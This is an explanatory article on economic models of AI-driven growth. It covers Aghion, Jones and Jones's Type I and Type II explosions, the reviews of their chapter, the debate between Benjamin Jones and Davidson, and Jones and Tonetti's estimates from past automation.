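# Aghion, Jones and Jones on Type I and Type II growth explosions from AI, and the limits on each

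## What are Type I and Type II growth explosions?

Type I and Type II growth explosions are two ways an economy could grow ever faster. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any given date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Both terms come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which circulated as a paper in 2017 and was published in 2019 as a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*.

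Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, in which the spinning jenny, the steam engine, electricity and the computer chip took over work that people used to do. Their model can therefore be checked against history, which presents a puzzle. Machines took over a great deal of work during the twentieth century, yet growth rates and the share of income going to the owners of capital stayed roughly constant. They ask whether both could remain steady if AI automated the production of goods, and then of ideas as well. They present their answers as speculation, meant to help shape a research agenda.

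### The parts of a growth model

A growth model starts from a production function, an equation that gives output (Y) in terms of capital (K), labor (L) and technology (A). Capital means machines, buildings and computers, and technology is the stock of ideas for using capital and labor well.

Capital, unlike labor, is made from output. Each year an economy saves and invests a fraction s of its output Y, while a fraction δ of its existing capital K wears out, so the capital stock changes by sY − δK. More output therefore brings more capital, which brings more output. Saved output does not turn into workers, and most of these models fix the number of workers or let it grow at a given rate. Seth Benzell, who reviewed the chapter in The Unjournal's evaluation of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, repeats the point that capital per person can always rise, whereas labor per person cannot.

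A shortage of workers normally stops capital from driving growth by itself. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrates the point with laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who need them most raises output. After ten billion, the next billion add almost nothing, because each laptop needs somebody to use it. If the same factories could also make AI systems able to do whatever a person does with a laptop, users would no longer be scarce, and the returns to building more machines would not have to diminish.

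Aghion and colleagues model partial automation by dividing production into many tasks. At first only labor can do a task; after automation, a unit of capital can do it instead. How much this helps depends on how easily one task can stand in for another, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers increase their relative use of an input when its relative price falls by 1%. Aghion and colleagues mostly assume an elasticity below one, which makes the tasks complements, as bicycle frames and wheels are. (In their notation the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so complements have a negative ρ.) If two equally important tasks have an elasticity of one half, and machines multiply the output of one without limit while the other stays where it was, total output only doubles. Aghion and colleagues connect this limit to Baumol's cost disease, the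 tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy.

The last part is the idea production function, which says how fast new technology appears. In a simple form it reads

dA/dt = A^φ × research effort,

where research effort comes from human researchers, from capital, or from both. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. With φ equal to 1, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. With φ below 1, the same researchers produce ever smaller percentage gains, and with φ below zero each discovery makes the next one harder to find even in absolute terms. If capital can do research, the equation closes a loop: ideas raise output, part of the output becomes capital, and the capital finds more ideas.

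### Two kinds of acceleration

Ordinary growth theory tries to explain steady exponential growth, in which output rises by about the same percentage every year. Type I and Type II explosions both depart from this pattern. In a Type I explosion, as Aghion and colleagues define it, growth rates "increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time". In a Type II explosion, "infinite output is achieved in finite time". A graph of output then has a vertical asymptote, meaning that output rises without limit as a particular date approaches.

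Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, but in popular use the word covers both types of explosion. Aghion, Jones and Jones read the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II event. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the term "the singularity", seems to them to expect only a Type I event, around 2045. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports that reading of Kurzweil, who preferred an equation without a vertical asymptote and doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

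Ord also gives a general test for telling the cases apart when the speed at which A grows depends only on its current level. The curve has a vertical asymptote exactly when the times taken by each successive gain in A, summed all the way to infinity, have a finite total. Otherwise there is no asymptote, however fast the curve climbs. Economists usually write the speed as a power of A, dA/dt = kA^r, which leaves out Type I explosions. Growth is exponential when r equals 1, but with r even slightly above 1 the total time is finite and the explosion is Type II. The equation dA/dt = A log A falls between these two cases. Its growth rate, log A, rises forever, but the total time is infinite, so the explosion is Type I.

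Type I paths also arise without any unusual equation if two things grow at once, as a numerical illustration shows. Suppose that capital can do every task in producing goods. Labor drops out of the equation, and output is simply Y = AK. Output then grows at the growth rate of technology (g) plus that of capital (sA − δ):

growth rate = g + sA − δ.

Suppose technology, A, starts at 0.5 and improves by 2% a year, with a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 5%. Growth starts at 7%. Technology doubles about every 35 years, so growth reaches 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70. It keeps rising forever but is finite at every date.

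In one example of a Type II explosion, capital does all the research and a fixed workforce makes the goods, so output grows at the same rate as technology (A). Capital then grows with technology and contributes roughly an extra factor of A to the idea production function. Aghion and colleagues use this approximation to reduce the system to dA/dt = A^(1+φ). The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^φ, which rises as technology improves if φ is above zero. In their solution, technology becomes infinite after 1/(φ × the initial growth rate) years. With initial growth of 2% and φ = 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years.

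| Years from the start | Growth rate, Type I illustration | Growth rate, Type II illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 2% |
| 35 | 17% | 3% |
| 50 | 24% | 4% |
| 70 | 37% | 7% |
| 90 | 56% | 20% |
| 99 | 68% | 200% |
| 100 | 69% | no finite value |

The parameters are round figures chosen to show the shapes of the two paths, and none of these numbers is a forecast. On the Type II path, the growth rate doubles after 50 years, then after another 25, then after another 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The Type I path has only finitely many doublings in any finite period.

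The Type I economy nevertheless grows faster for the first 96 years. "Type II" refers to the more extreme long-run outcome, regardless of how soon anybody would notice the change. The blow-up date is also very sensitive to φ. It comes after 50 years with φ = 1 and after 500 years with φ = 0.1. With φ = 0, growth stays at 2% and never blows up.

### The types are not sectors

Type I and Type II describe paths of growth, and the path depends on other assumptions besides which sector is automated. These illustrations therefore do not mean that automating goods always gives Type I and automating research always gives Type II.

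If capital does every task in goods production but technology stands still, growth is a constant 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05, using the formula above), which is not an explosion of either type. A Type I explosion requires technology to keep improving without limit. Philip Trammell, the chapter's other reviewer for The Unjournal, points out that this improvement need not be exponential. A constant number of human researchers would be enough, even if the percentage growth rate of ideas kept falling, as long as the stock of ideas could grow without limit.

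Automating goods production can even lead to a Type II explosion. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a review of such models, describes an economy with no research sector, in which people learn how to improve machines by producing things. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If improvements arrive in proportion to output, and existing ideas make new improvements neither easier nor harder to find, automating more than half of the goods tasks is enough for output to become infinite in finite time.

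Full automation of research produces a Type II explosion in Aghion, Jones and Jones's basic model only if φ is above zero. If φ is negative, the growth rate falls as technology advances, even if machines do all the research. Trammell and Korinek also find a case in which automating research gives a Type I path. This case requires complementary research tasks, a φ of exactly 1, and automation that keeps spreading through the remaining tasks without ever reaching the last one.

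A later version of the review, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), uses somewhat different terms: "double-exponential" and "hyperbolic" growth. These are the most common examples of Type I and Type II respectively, though neither term covers its whole type.

### Explosive growth and the problem of infinity

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full report behind the laptop example, defines a third term, explosive growth, as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30% it would double every two or three. Explosive growth is defined by the annual growth rate, whereas Type I and Type II describe what happens to that rate in the long run. In the illustrations above, the Type I economy passes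 30% after about 60 years and the Type II economy after about 93.

An economy can also cross Davidson's line without either type of explosion. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheap enough to replace workers. The growth rate then stays at 45% because land is limited.

Infinite output is physically impossible, which is an obvious objection to Type II explosions. Trammell and Korinek agree, but add that physics also rules out eternal exponential growth, and economists routinely use exponential models because they fit for a while. Trammell makes the same reply in a review of the chapter, arguing that even constant output could presumably not last forever, so objections of this kind "miss the point". Trammell treats the two types as a guide to when AI should be expected to accelerate growth, and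 roughly how sharply. Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a literal infinity. Researchers who use these models generally expect them to stop fitting before the date when modelled output becomes infinite.

The reply answers the charge of absurdity, but if something always intervenes before the asymptote, nobody will ever observe the feature that defines a Type II explosion. Over any period that could actually occur, the parameters matter at least as much as the type. The table shows this, since an observer comparing the two economies in year 70 would pick the wrong one as the more explosive.

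Ord argues that one likely obstacle to Type II growth is the time each trip takes around the feedback loop, from better technology to new machines to better technology again. A Type II path requires infinitely many trips before a fixed date, so the time per trip has to shrink quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. If a trip can never take less than a month, say, growth may still accelerate from one trip to the next, but only finitely many trips fit before any date, so there is no vertical asymptote.

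## When does automation produce an explosion?

Aghion and colleagues answer this question with four examples. In the first, capital takes over all of goods production; in the second, all of research; and in the third, part of both. In the fourth, an AI improves itself. The examples differ mainly in whether a scarce input, usually human labor, still limits the feedback from output to capital to ideas.

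### Machines make all the goods

As long as people do some of the tasks and the tasks are complements, the fixed supply of labor limits output. Suppose that from some date capital can do every task. The economy can then spread its machines evenly over all the tasks, so doubling the machines doubles the amount of each task done. Output therefore doubles, however poorly one task substitutes for another. This gives the equation Y = AK from the previous section.

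In this economy machines make machines, and Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number that one machine can build in a year. As A rises, each generation of machines builds new ones faster than the one before. In their illustration, the number of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

The explosion is only Type I because technology, A, grows at a rate g set outside the model. Extra output builds more machines but does not speed up invention.

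### Machines do all the research

In the Type II example from the previous section, a fixed number of workers (L) make the goods, so Y = AL, while capital does all the research:

dA/dt = K × A^φ.

If capital keeps pace with technology, this becomes dA/dt = A^(1+φ). Dividing both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrating gives

A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ),

where A₀ is the starting level of technology. If φ is above zero, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(φA₀^φ). Because A is the bracket raised to a negative power, A passes every finite level before that date.

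Putting A in the place of K is a shortcut, since capital takes time to accumulate. The full argument tracks both growth rates. With no depreciation, and with units chosen so that sL = 1, they are

growth of A = (K/A) × A^φ, and growth of K = A/K.

Multiplying the growth rates of capital and technology cancels the ratio of K to A and leaves A^φ. Technology must eventually grow faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, K/A and the growth rate of capital would stay constant, but the growth rate of technology would keep rising with A^φ, so the rates could not stay equal. The growth rate of A is therefore eventually the larger of two numbers whose product is A^φ, so it must exceed A^(φ/2). The exponent is half what the shortcut gives because capital lags behind ideas, but a growth rate that rises with any positive power of A is still enough for a Type II explosion.

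This example assumes that doubling the machines doubles the rate of discovery. Trammell and Korinek allow for research that scales less well by raising research effort to a power λ. The condition for a Type II explosion then changes from φ > 0 to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, and whether it exceeds 1 is an empirical question.

### Machines do part of both

Full automation is a strong assumption, and Aghion and colleagues show that a Type II explosion can occur without it if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is above one. Researchers are then not essential, and accumulating capital is enough to produce infinite output in finite time under fairly general conditions, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues regard this result as one reason to doubt that the elasticity is above one. If it is below one, the tasks left to people eventually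 limit output, so growth does not explode until capital can do every task.

An elasticity of exactly one lies between these cases, and economists call it Cobb-Douglas production. A fixed supply of labor then slows output without ever capping it. Let α be the share of goods tasks that capital does and β its share of research tasks, with the numbers of workers and researchers constant. Leaving out constants,

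Y = A^σ × K^α, and dA/dt = K^β × A^φ.

The exponent σ measures how strongly technology raises output. If σ is 1, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% for a given amount of capital.

Whether this economy explodes depends on what happens when a small improvement goes once around the loop:

- **From technology to capital.** Suppose technology is 1% better. Output rises, so investment rises, and capital accumulates until wear and tear catches up with investment. At that point K is proportional to A^σ × K^α, which means that K is proportional to A^(σ/(1 − α)). Better technology by 1% therefore supports about σ/(1 − α) percent more capital.
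- **From capital to technology.** The growth rate of technology is K^β/A^(1 − φ). Extra capital raises it, and a higher level of technology lowers it if φ is below 1. If capital is 1% larger, technology can be about β/(1 − φ) percent more advanced and still grow at the same rate.

Multiplying the two effects gives the strength of the whole loop:

γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)].

If γ is above 1, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, each round is larger than the last, and the result is a Type II explosion. If γ equals 1, growth settles at a constant percentage rate. If γ is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and sustained exponential growth again requires a growing population.

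Suppose that capital does half of the tasks in each sector and that φ is also one half, so α = β = φ = 1/2. The first factor is σ/0.5, or 2σ, and the second is 0.5/0.5, or 1. So γ = 2σ, and output becomes infinite in finite time if σ is above one half, even though people still do half of the work. With σ = 1, a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more capital, which supports technology that is 2% better.

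The formula also shows that automation in one sector can make up for a lack of it in the other. For σ = 1, the table gives the threshold that capital's share of goods tasks must exceed for γ to pass 1.

| φ | Capital does 25% of research tasks | Capital does 50% of research tasks | Capital does all research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | no goods automation needed |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
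| −1 | 87.5% | 75% | 50% |
| −3 | 94% | 87.5% | 75% |

The last column includes the economy in which machines do all the research and people make all the goods. In that economy, α = 0 and β = 1, so γ = 1/(1 − φ), which exceeds 1 only if φ is above zero, as before.

Trammell and Korinek call an elasticity of exactly one an "edge case". They report that labor and capital are currently complements, or at most on the borderline. If the elasticity is even slightly below one, the tasks left to people must eventually stop the explosion, although the ceiling may be high. In the earlier example of two equally important tasks, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the ceiling from 2 times initial output to 512 times. An economy could therefore grow explosively for a long time before the ceiling slowed it.

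### A faulty proof and its replacements

The published chapter's proof of the condition γ > 1 contained an error, though the condition itself is correct. Trammell (2023) pointed out the error and supplied a correct proof in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*. He found five mistakes in the chapter, in addition to five already corrected in a copy on one author's website. None overturned the main conclusions, but Trammell thought they made it harder for readers to trust results they had not checked.

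The original proof, like the proof for automated research, multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology, then replaced terms until only A remained. In the last step, labelled "collecting terms", the growth rate of A must exceed A^((γ − 1)/2). This does not follow from the line before, and it is too strong. In the example with α = β = φ = 1/2 and σ = 1, it would make the growth rate rise at least as fast as the square root of A, but the growth rate actually rises with the fourth root. The explosion still happens because the fourth root is a positive power of A.

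In Trammell's proof, capital growth accelerates when σ times the growth rate of technology exceeds (1 − α) times the growth rate of capital. Technology growth accelerates when β times the growth rate of capital exceeds (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. Multiplying the two inequalities shows that they can hold together only if γ is above 1. The rest of the proof shows that, when γ is above 1, both growth rates keep rising, fast enough to reach infinity by a finite date.

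Jones (2026) writes in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* that he had always suspected a cleaner proof existed and considered the problem an excellent test for AI models. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a cleaner proof on December 13, 2025. Jones's prompt had already defined γ and stated that the singularity occurs when γ exceeds 1, so the model had to prove and explain a known condition.

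The new proof depends on measuring capital and technology in different units:

k = K^(1 − α) and a = A^(1 − φ).

The difficulty in the original equations is that each variable affects its own growth, through the terms K^α and A^φ. Differentiating K^(1 − α) produces a factor of K^(−α), which cancels the K^α, and the same happens for technology. Apart from depreciation, each variable now drives only the other:

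dk/dt = constant × a^n, where n = σ/(1 − φ),

da/dt = constant × k^m, where m = β/(1 − α).

The product of the two exponents, mn, equals γ. Solving the two equations together shows that da/dt eventually grows like a^η, where η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1). The explosion is therefore Type II if η > 1, which is true exactly when mn > 1. In the half-and-half example with σ = 1, m is 1 and n is 2, so η is 1.5.

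Depreciation subtracts a term proportional to k from the first equation. It can delay the explosion but cannot prevent it, because the feedback eventually grows more than proportionally with k. Jones says he wishes he had found this argument in 2017.

### AI that improves itself

In the examples so far, superintelligence could appear as a by-product, because better technology for all tasks includes better technology for thinking. Many futurists expect the reverse order, in which an AI first makes itself vastly more intelligent and then transforms the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this by separating cognitive tasks from physical ones. Cognitive ability follows the same kind of equation as before:

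dA_cognitive/dt = A_cognitive^(1+φ).

The 1 in the exponent can be read as reflecting that a system twice as able does twice as much research on itself, while φ describes how past improvements affect the search for further ones. If φ is above zero, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. This φ concerns improvements to AI and could differ from the φ for technology in general.

An explosion in intelligence does not by itself make output explode. Output would explode too if the economy could do without physical tasks, or if the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive tasks were at least one. Aghion and colleagues think it is uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, in which case the direct effect on output could be modest.

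The indirect route is for the AI to improve the physical tasks. Suppose the rate of progress in physical technology depends on cognitive ability raised to some positive power, multiplied by an ordinary combination of capital and labor. As cognitive ability goes to infinity, so do physical technology and output. This assumes that intelligence can overcome every physical obstacle. Aghion and colleagues also mention that physical productivity might instead have a fixed maximum, which would rule out infinite output however intelligent the AI became.

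### Machines do everything

The chapter's examples do not include one in which capital does every task in both sectors, the case that corresponds most directly to AI that can replace people at all work. Trammell points out that the result for partial automation already covers this case. As α approaches 1, the factor σ/(1 − α) grows without limit, so γ passes 1 whatever the value of φ. Fully automating both goods production and research therefore always produces a Type II explosion, however hard ideas become to find. Trammell thought this could have been the headline result, but "it is not even quite stated, let alone emphasized".

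A short calculation shows why φ stops mattering. If capital makes all the goods, it grows at the rate sA, leaving out depreciation. If it also does all the research, dA/dt = K × A^φ. Dividing the equation for capital by the equation for technology gives dK/dA = s × A^(1 − φ), so K ends up proportional to A^(2 − φ). Putting this back into the research equation gives

dA/dt = constant × A^(2 − φ) × A^φ = constant × A².

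The two φ terms cancel. When ideas are harder to find, the economy builds more machines for each technological advance. A low φ can still delay the explosion by making the constant smaller.

In the previous section's Type I economy, the growth rate reached 37% after 70 years. If its machines also did the research, and technology again improved by 2% a year at the start, output would become infinite after about 64 years, even with φ as low as −3.

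The claim that an explosion always follows depends on some assumptions. The machines must be productive enough to replace themselves as they wear out, or the loop may never start. The supply of ideas must also be unlimited, and research must have no maximum speed.

Trammell otherwise evaluated the chapter very favorably, rating it 92 out of 100 and calling it the best economics paper yet published on its subject, but complained that its examples were unsystematic and that it ended by emphasizing the obstacles to explosive growth. Trammell guessed that this restraint came from fear of how economists would react, given the poor record of past warnings about machines replacing workers. In their reply, Aghion and colleagues wrote of the two reviewers, "They make many excellent points, and we agree with them all." They attributed the chapter's breadth to its origins in the National Bureau of Economic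 Research's first conference on the economics of AI, which had brought the three of them together.

### Which sector matters more?

Aghion and colleagues describe automating research as an even stronger source of acceleration than automating the production of goods. Trammell and Korinek put more emphasis on production in the current version of their review, which appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They find that fully automating production would "robustly" and dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research, but that automating research alone might not. The table summarizes their classification, where r is again the returns to research.

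| What capital can do | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| All goods production | Type I if technology keeps improving exponentially; faster exponential growth if land is also a limiting input |
| All research, with r below 1 | Faster growth, but no explosion |
| All research, with r equal to 1 | Type I if the population keeps growing |
| All research, with r above 1 | Type II |
| All research, with a maximum rate of technological progress | Higher growth, up to a fixed limit |
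| Both, with a maximum rate of technological progress | Type I |
| Both, without such a maximum | Type II, unless research feedback is very weak and natural resources limit output |

Automating production has a more reliable effect than automating research because machines that build machines remove the shortage of workers directly, whatever the value of φ. If capital does only the research, each discovery still has to raise output through a limited workforce. For example, if r is one half and the population grows by 1% a year, automating research doubles the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.5% to 1% a year but does not produce an explosion.

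The rows with a maximum rate of progress reflect a disagreement about how research works. Most of the results above rely on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas become harder to find and a shortage of researchers holds back technology. Other theories emphasize different constraints. Some research may have to happen in sequence, so that extra researchers eventually add nothing. In other theories, firms invest in a new product only if they expect to profit from it for a while before a rival replaces it. Very fast innovation would remove that incentive, and an appendix to the original chapter describes a case in which automating part of research slows growth. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that the effective altruism community has relied too heavily on the semi-endogenous view, partly because its main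 proponent, Charles Jones, also happens to be interested in AI.

Automating research may soon lead to automating goods production as well. Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research could bring a temporary burst of progress even with r below 1, as large amounts of capital go into research. If that burst produced machines that could do the remaining work in goods production, the acceleration would become permanent.

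## How far do human-only and hard-to-improve tasks hold back output?

As long as some tasks need people, the people doing them limit output. This limit rises as machines take over tasks and free workers for the remaining ones. Aghion and colleagues show that this process can produce ordinary, steady growth even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

### Steady growth as machines take over

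In Aghion and colleagues' model of goods production, capital does a share α of the tasks and labor does the rest. If firms spread both inputs evenly, each automated task gets K/α units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − α) workers. Output is then

Y = A × [α(K/α)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where ρ is negative because the tasks are complements. The equation is easiest to read when ρ is −1, which means an elasticity of one half. With A fixed at 1, it becomes

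1/Y = α²/K + (1 − α)²/L.

The two terms add up like the times for two legs of a journey. However fast machines complete one leg, the whole journey still takes at least as long as the human leg.

If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human term, (1 − α)²/L, shrinks by about 2% a year. Half of this comes from having fewer tasks left, and half from having more workers for each. In the long run, output grows by 2% a year, and so does capital, because people save a constant fraction of output. The same pace of automation would give 3% growth if ρ were −0.5, but only 1.5% if ρ were −2.

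Labor also keeps a stable share of income. Automation gives capital more tasks to do, but it also makes the products of those tasks cheaper, so people spend a smaller part of their income on each. With ρ at −1, the two effects balance when capital's share equals the sum of the growth and depreciation rates divided by the saving rate. With 2% growth and the earlier examples' saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation rate of 5%, capital's share is 0.07/0.2, or 35%, so workers would still earn about two thirds of all income when machines did 99% of the tasks.

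This is one explanation of how a century of automation could leave growth rates and income shares roughly constant. It assumes that automation is the only kind of technological progress. Aghion and colleagues call that too extreme, since tractors and computers also improve after they replace people. In another of their simulations, general technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share of income constant. Growth still accelerates, so a stable labor share does not by itself show that growth is steady.

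### When capital becomes the scarce input

The steady path also breaks down if automation outpaces saving. Capital's share of income cannot exceed 100%, and in the example above it reaches 100% when growth is 15% a year (15% growth plus 5% depreciation, divided by the 20% saving rate). Automating 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year would bring growth to that limit. If automation is any faster, firms don't have enough machines for all the tasks that machines could do. Capital becomes the scarce input, and the economy approaches Y = AK, the equation for full automation, although people always have some tasks left.

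Growth would then settle at 15%, or keep rising in a Type I explosion if technology also improved. Aghion and colleagues mention this exception only in a footnote, crediting Pascual Restrepo. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) also study whether saving keeps up with automation, and find that wages can fall before automation is complete if it doesn't.

### What if half of all tasks became free?

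Benjamin Jones and Tom Davidson disagreed about how much output could rise before human-only tasks stopped it. *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Jones's review of Davidson's 2021 report, called growth of 30% a year very unlikely. Jones cited an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with one combine harvester. Such machines made corn cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. He expected the GDP share of whatever AI does well to shrink in the same way. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, he wrote, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that the standard value of the substitution parameter ρ, as he understood it, was −0.5, and that output would then rise fourfold.

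Both numbers come from one formula. Suppose that every task starts with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. In the production function, each task contributes its output raised to the power ρ. Because ρ is negative, a task with infinite output contributes zero. If half of the tasks drop out of the sum in this way, output becomes

0.5^(1/ρ).

This equals 4 when ρ is −0.5 and 2 when ρ is −1. Benjamin Jones's figure of 1.5 requires a ρ of about −1.7.

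The formula keeps every worker in their original task. But if AI does half of the tasks at no cost, the people who used to do them can move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets twice as much labor, which doubles the result if the new workers are as productive there as the existing ones.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output if nobody changes tasks | Output if freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
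| 0.67 (Davidson) | −0.5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.37 (Benjamin Jones) | −1.7 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | −4 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |

Moving workers therefore matters a lot when tasks are strong complements. Even if one task could not replace another at all, output would still double. But retraining would take time, and an accountant may never be as good an electrician as someone who chose the trade.

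Davidson's main reply was that a large one-off gain can mean years of very fast growth. At 30% a year, output takes a little over five years to quadruple. Benjamin Jones objected that prices fall as soon as quantities rise, so there is no period of fast growth before Baumol's cost disease sets in. But the formula already includes the cost disease, so the fourfold rise is what remains after it. Much of the gain also comes early. With ρ at −0.5, making half the tasks ten times as productive raises output 2.3-fold.

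After that, AI would have to improve other parts of the economy for fast growth to continue. Davidson suggested that it might design and control construction robots, or invent ways to extend life that people would pay a great deal for. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, which would make people about 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

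Some tasks might remain human for political reasons. Jones expected doctors, lawyers and unionized government workers to resist being replaced. Davidson accepted that this resistance could cause long delays, but doubted that it could prevent explosive growth permanently. If one region allowed full automation, its economy would grow faster than the others until they did the same or it made up most of the world economy.

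### Estimates from past automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use history to estimate how quickly this limit might rise. In their model, people and machines differ in productivity at each task, and a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The machine and the worker cost the same at that moment, so the gain comes only afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

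Official statistics don't record what fraction of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was at different dates, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They put the automated share for US private business at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. With an elasticity of 0.3, their March 2026 draft implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

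These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are preliminary.

They illustrate the limit with infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and the formula for free tasks still works with that share of spending in place of the share of tasks. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. The gain could be larger if free software also helped to automate other work, which the calculation leaves out.

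To include such effects, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which better technology automates more tasks in both research and goods production. In the slower of two simulations, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate estimated for private business. In the faster one, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where they are estimated to outpace people by 9.5 percentage points a year.

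In the slower simulation, growth takes several decades to rise from 2% to 3% a year. The March draft puts income in 2060 just 13% above its old trend, compared with 19% in the January draft and 15% in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk Charles Jones gave in May 2026. For about 75 years, growth follows much the same path whether machines eventually do everything, never do the last 3% of tasks, or approach full automation without reaching it. After that, full automation leads to a Type II explosion, but if people always do the last 3% of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts the explosion about two centuries away.

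In the latest version, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the faster simulation. In the March draft, that simulation has income becoming infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The choice between the two speeds therefore matters far more than any of the revisions.

The slower economy is also close to exploding. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that works like γ for an economy that approaches full automation without reaching it. Growth explodes if this measure is above 1, and it is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. With the population growing by 1% a year, economic growth would eventually reach 19% a year at 0.95 and 9% at 0.90. The historical data can hardly be precise enough to tell these cases apart, although the early decades would look similar in all of them.

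Charles Jones (2026), in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, draws on this work to argue that AI may well accelerate growth, but slowly. He notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the essay's broader version of the software example, in which AI replaces all cognitive labor. If that labor made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. This matches the last row of the table above, in which nobody changes tasks. If all the freed inputs could move to other work, output would rise 2.4-fold.

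Jones also points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electrification, the combustion engine and the internet did not visibly change that long-run rate. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, in which case AI might be the next invention needed to keep it at 2%. Jones expects the dangers of AI to arrive sooner than the benefits, because damage to a single essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

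### Would automation keep to its old pace?

Critics of these projections mostly accept that scarce tasks limit output, but they doubt that human tasks will remain scarce for as long as Jones and Tonetti assume.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in the faster simulation. The difference comes almost entirely from the expected date of general-purpose robots. Bayesian Investor expects them around 2030, while the slower simulation implies that machines will not match human labor in general until the 2040s or later. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many tasks.

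In both the critic's account and the model, the elasticity no longer matters once machines can do every task. The prediction for 2030 is much less secure, because it extrapolates from rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are relatively ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring overnight for a confused patient with dementia.

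Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, the tasks that hold back output are also the ones people pay most for, so companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at them. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow through investment. These workers could directly relieve the shortage of human labor, which is the main limit on growth in the model.

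Coey also worries that AI may change the parameters estimated from the past, for example by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries, which would raise φ. The model also treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task, so in the model better machines cannot help a person do a bottleneck task faster. All of these changes would speed up growth, but Coey has not modeled them, so cannot say by how much. The faster simulation crudely captures some of these possibilities by having machines improve more quickly at everything.

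### Tasks that machines can do but not improve

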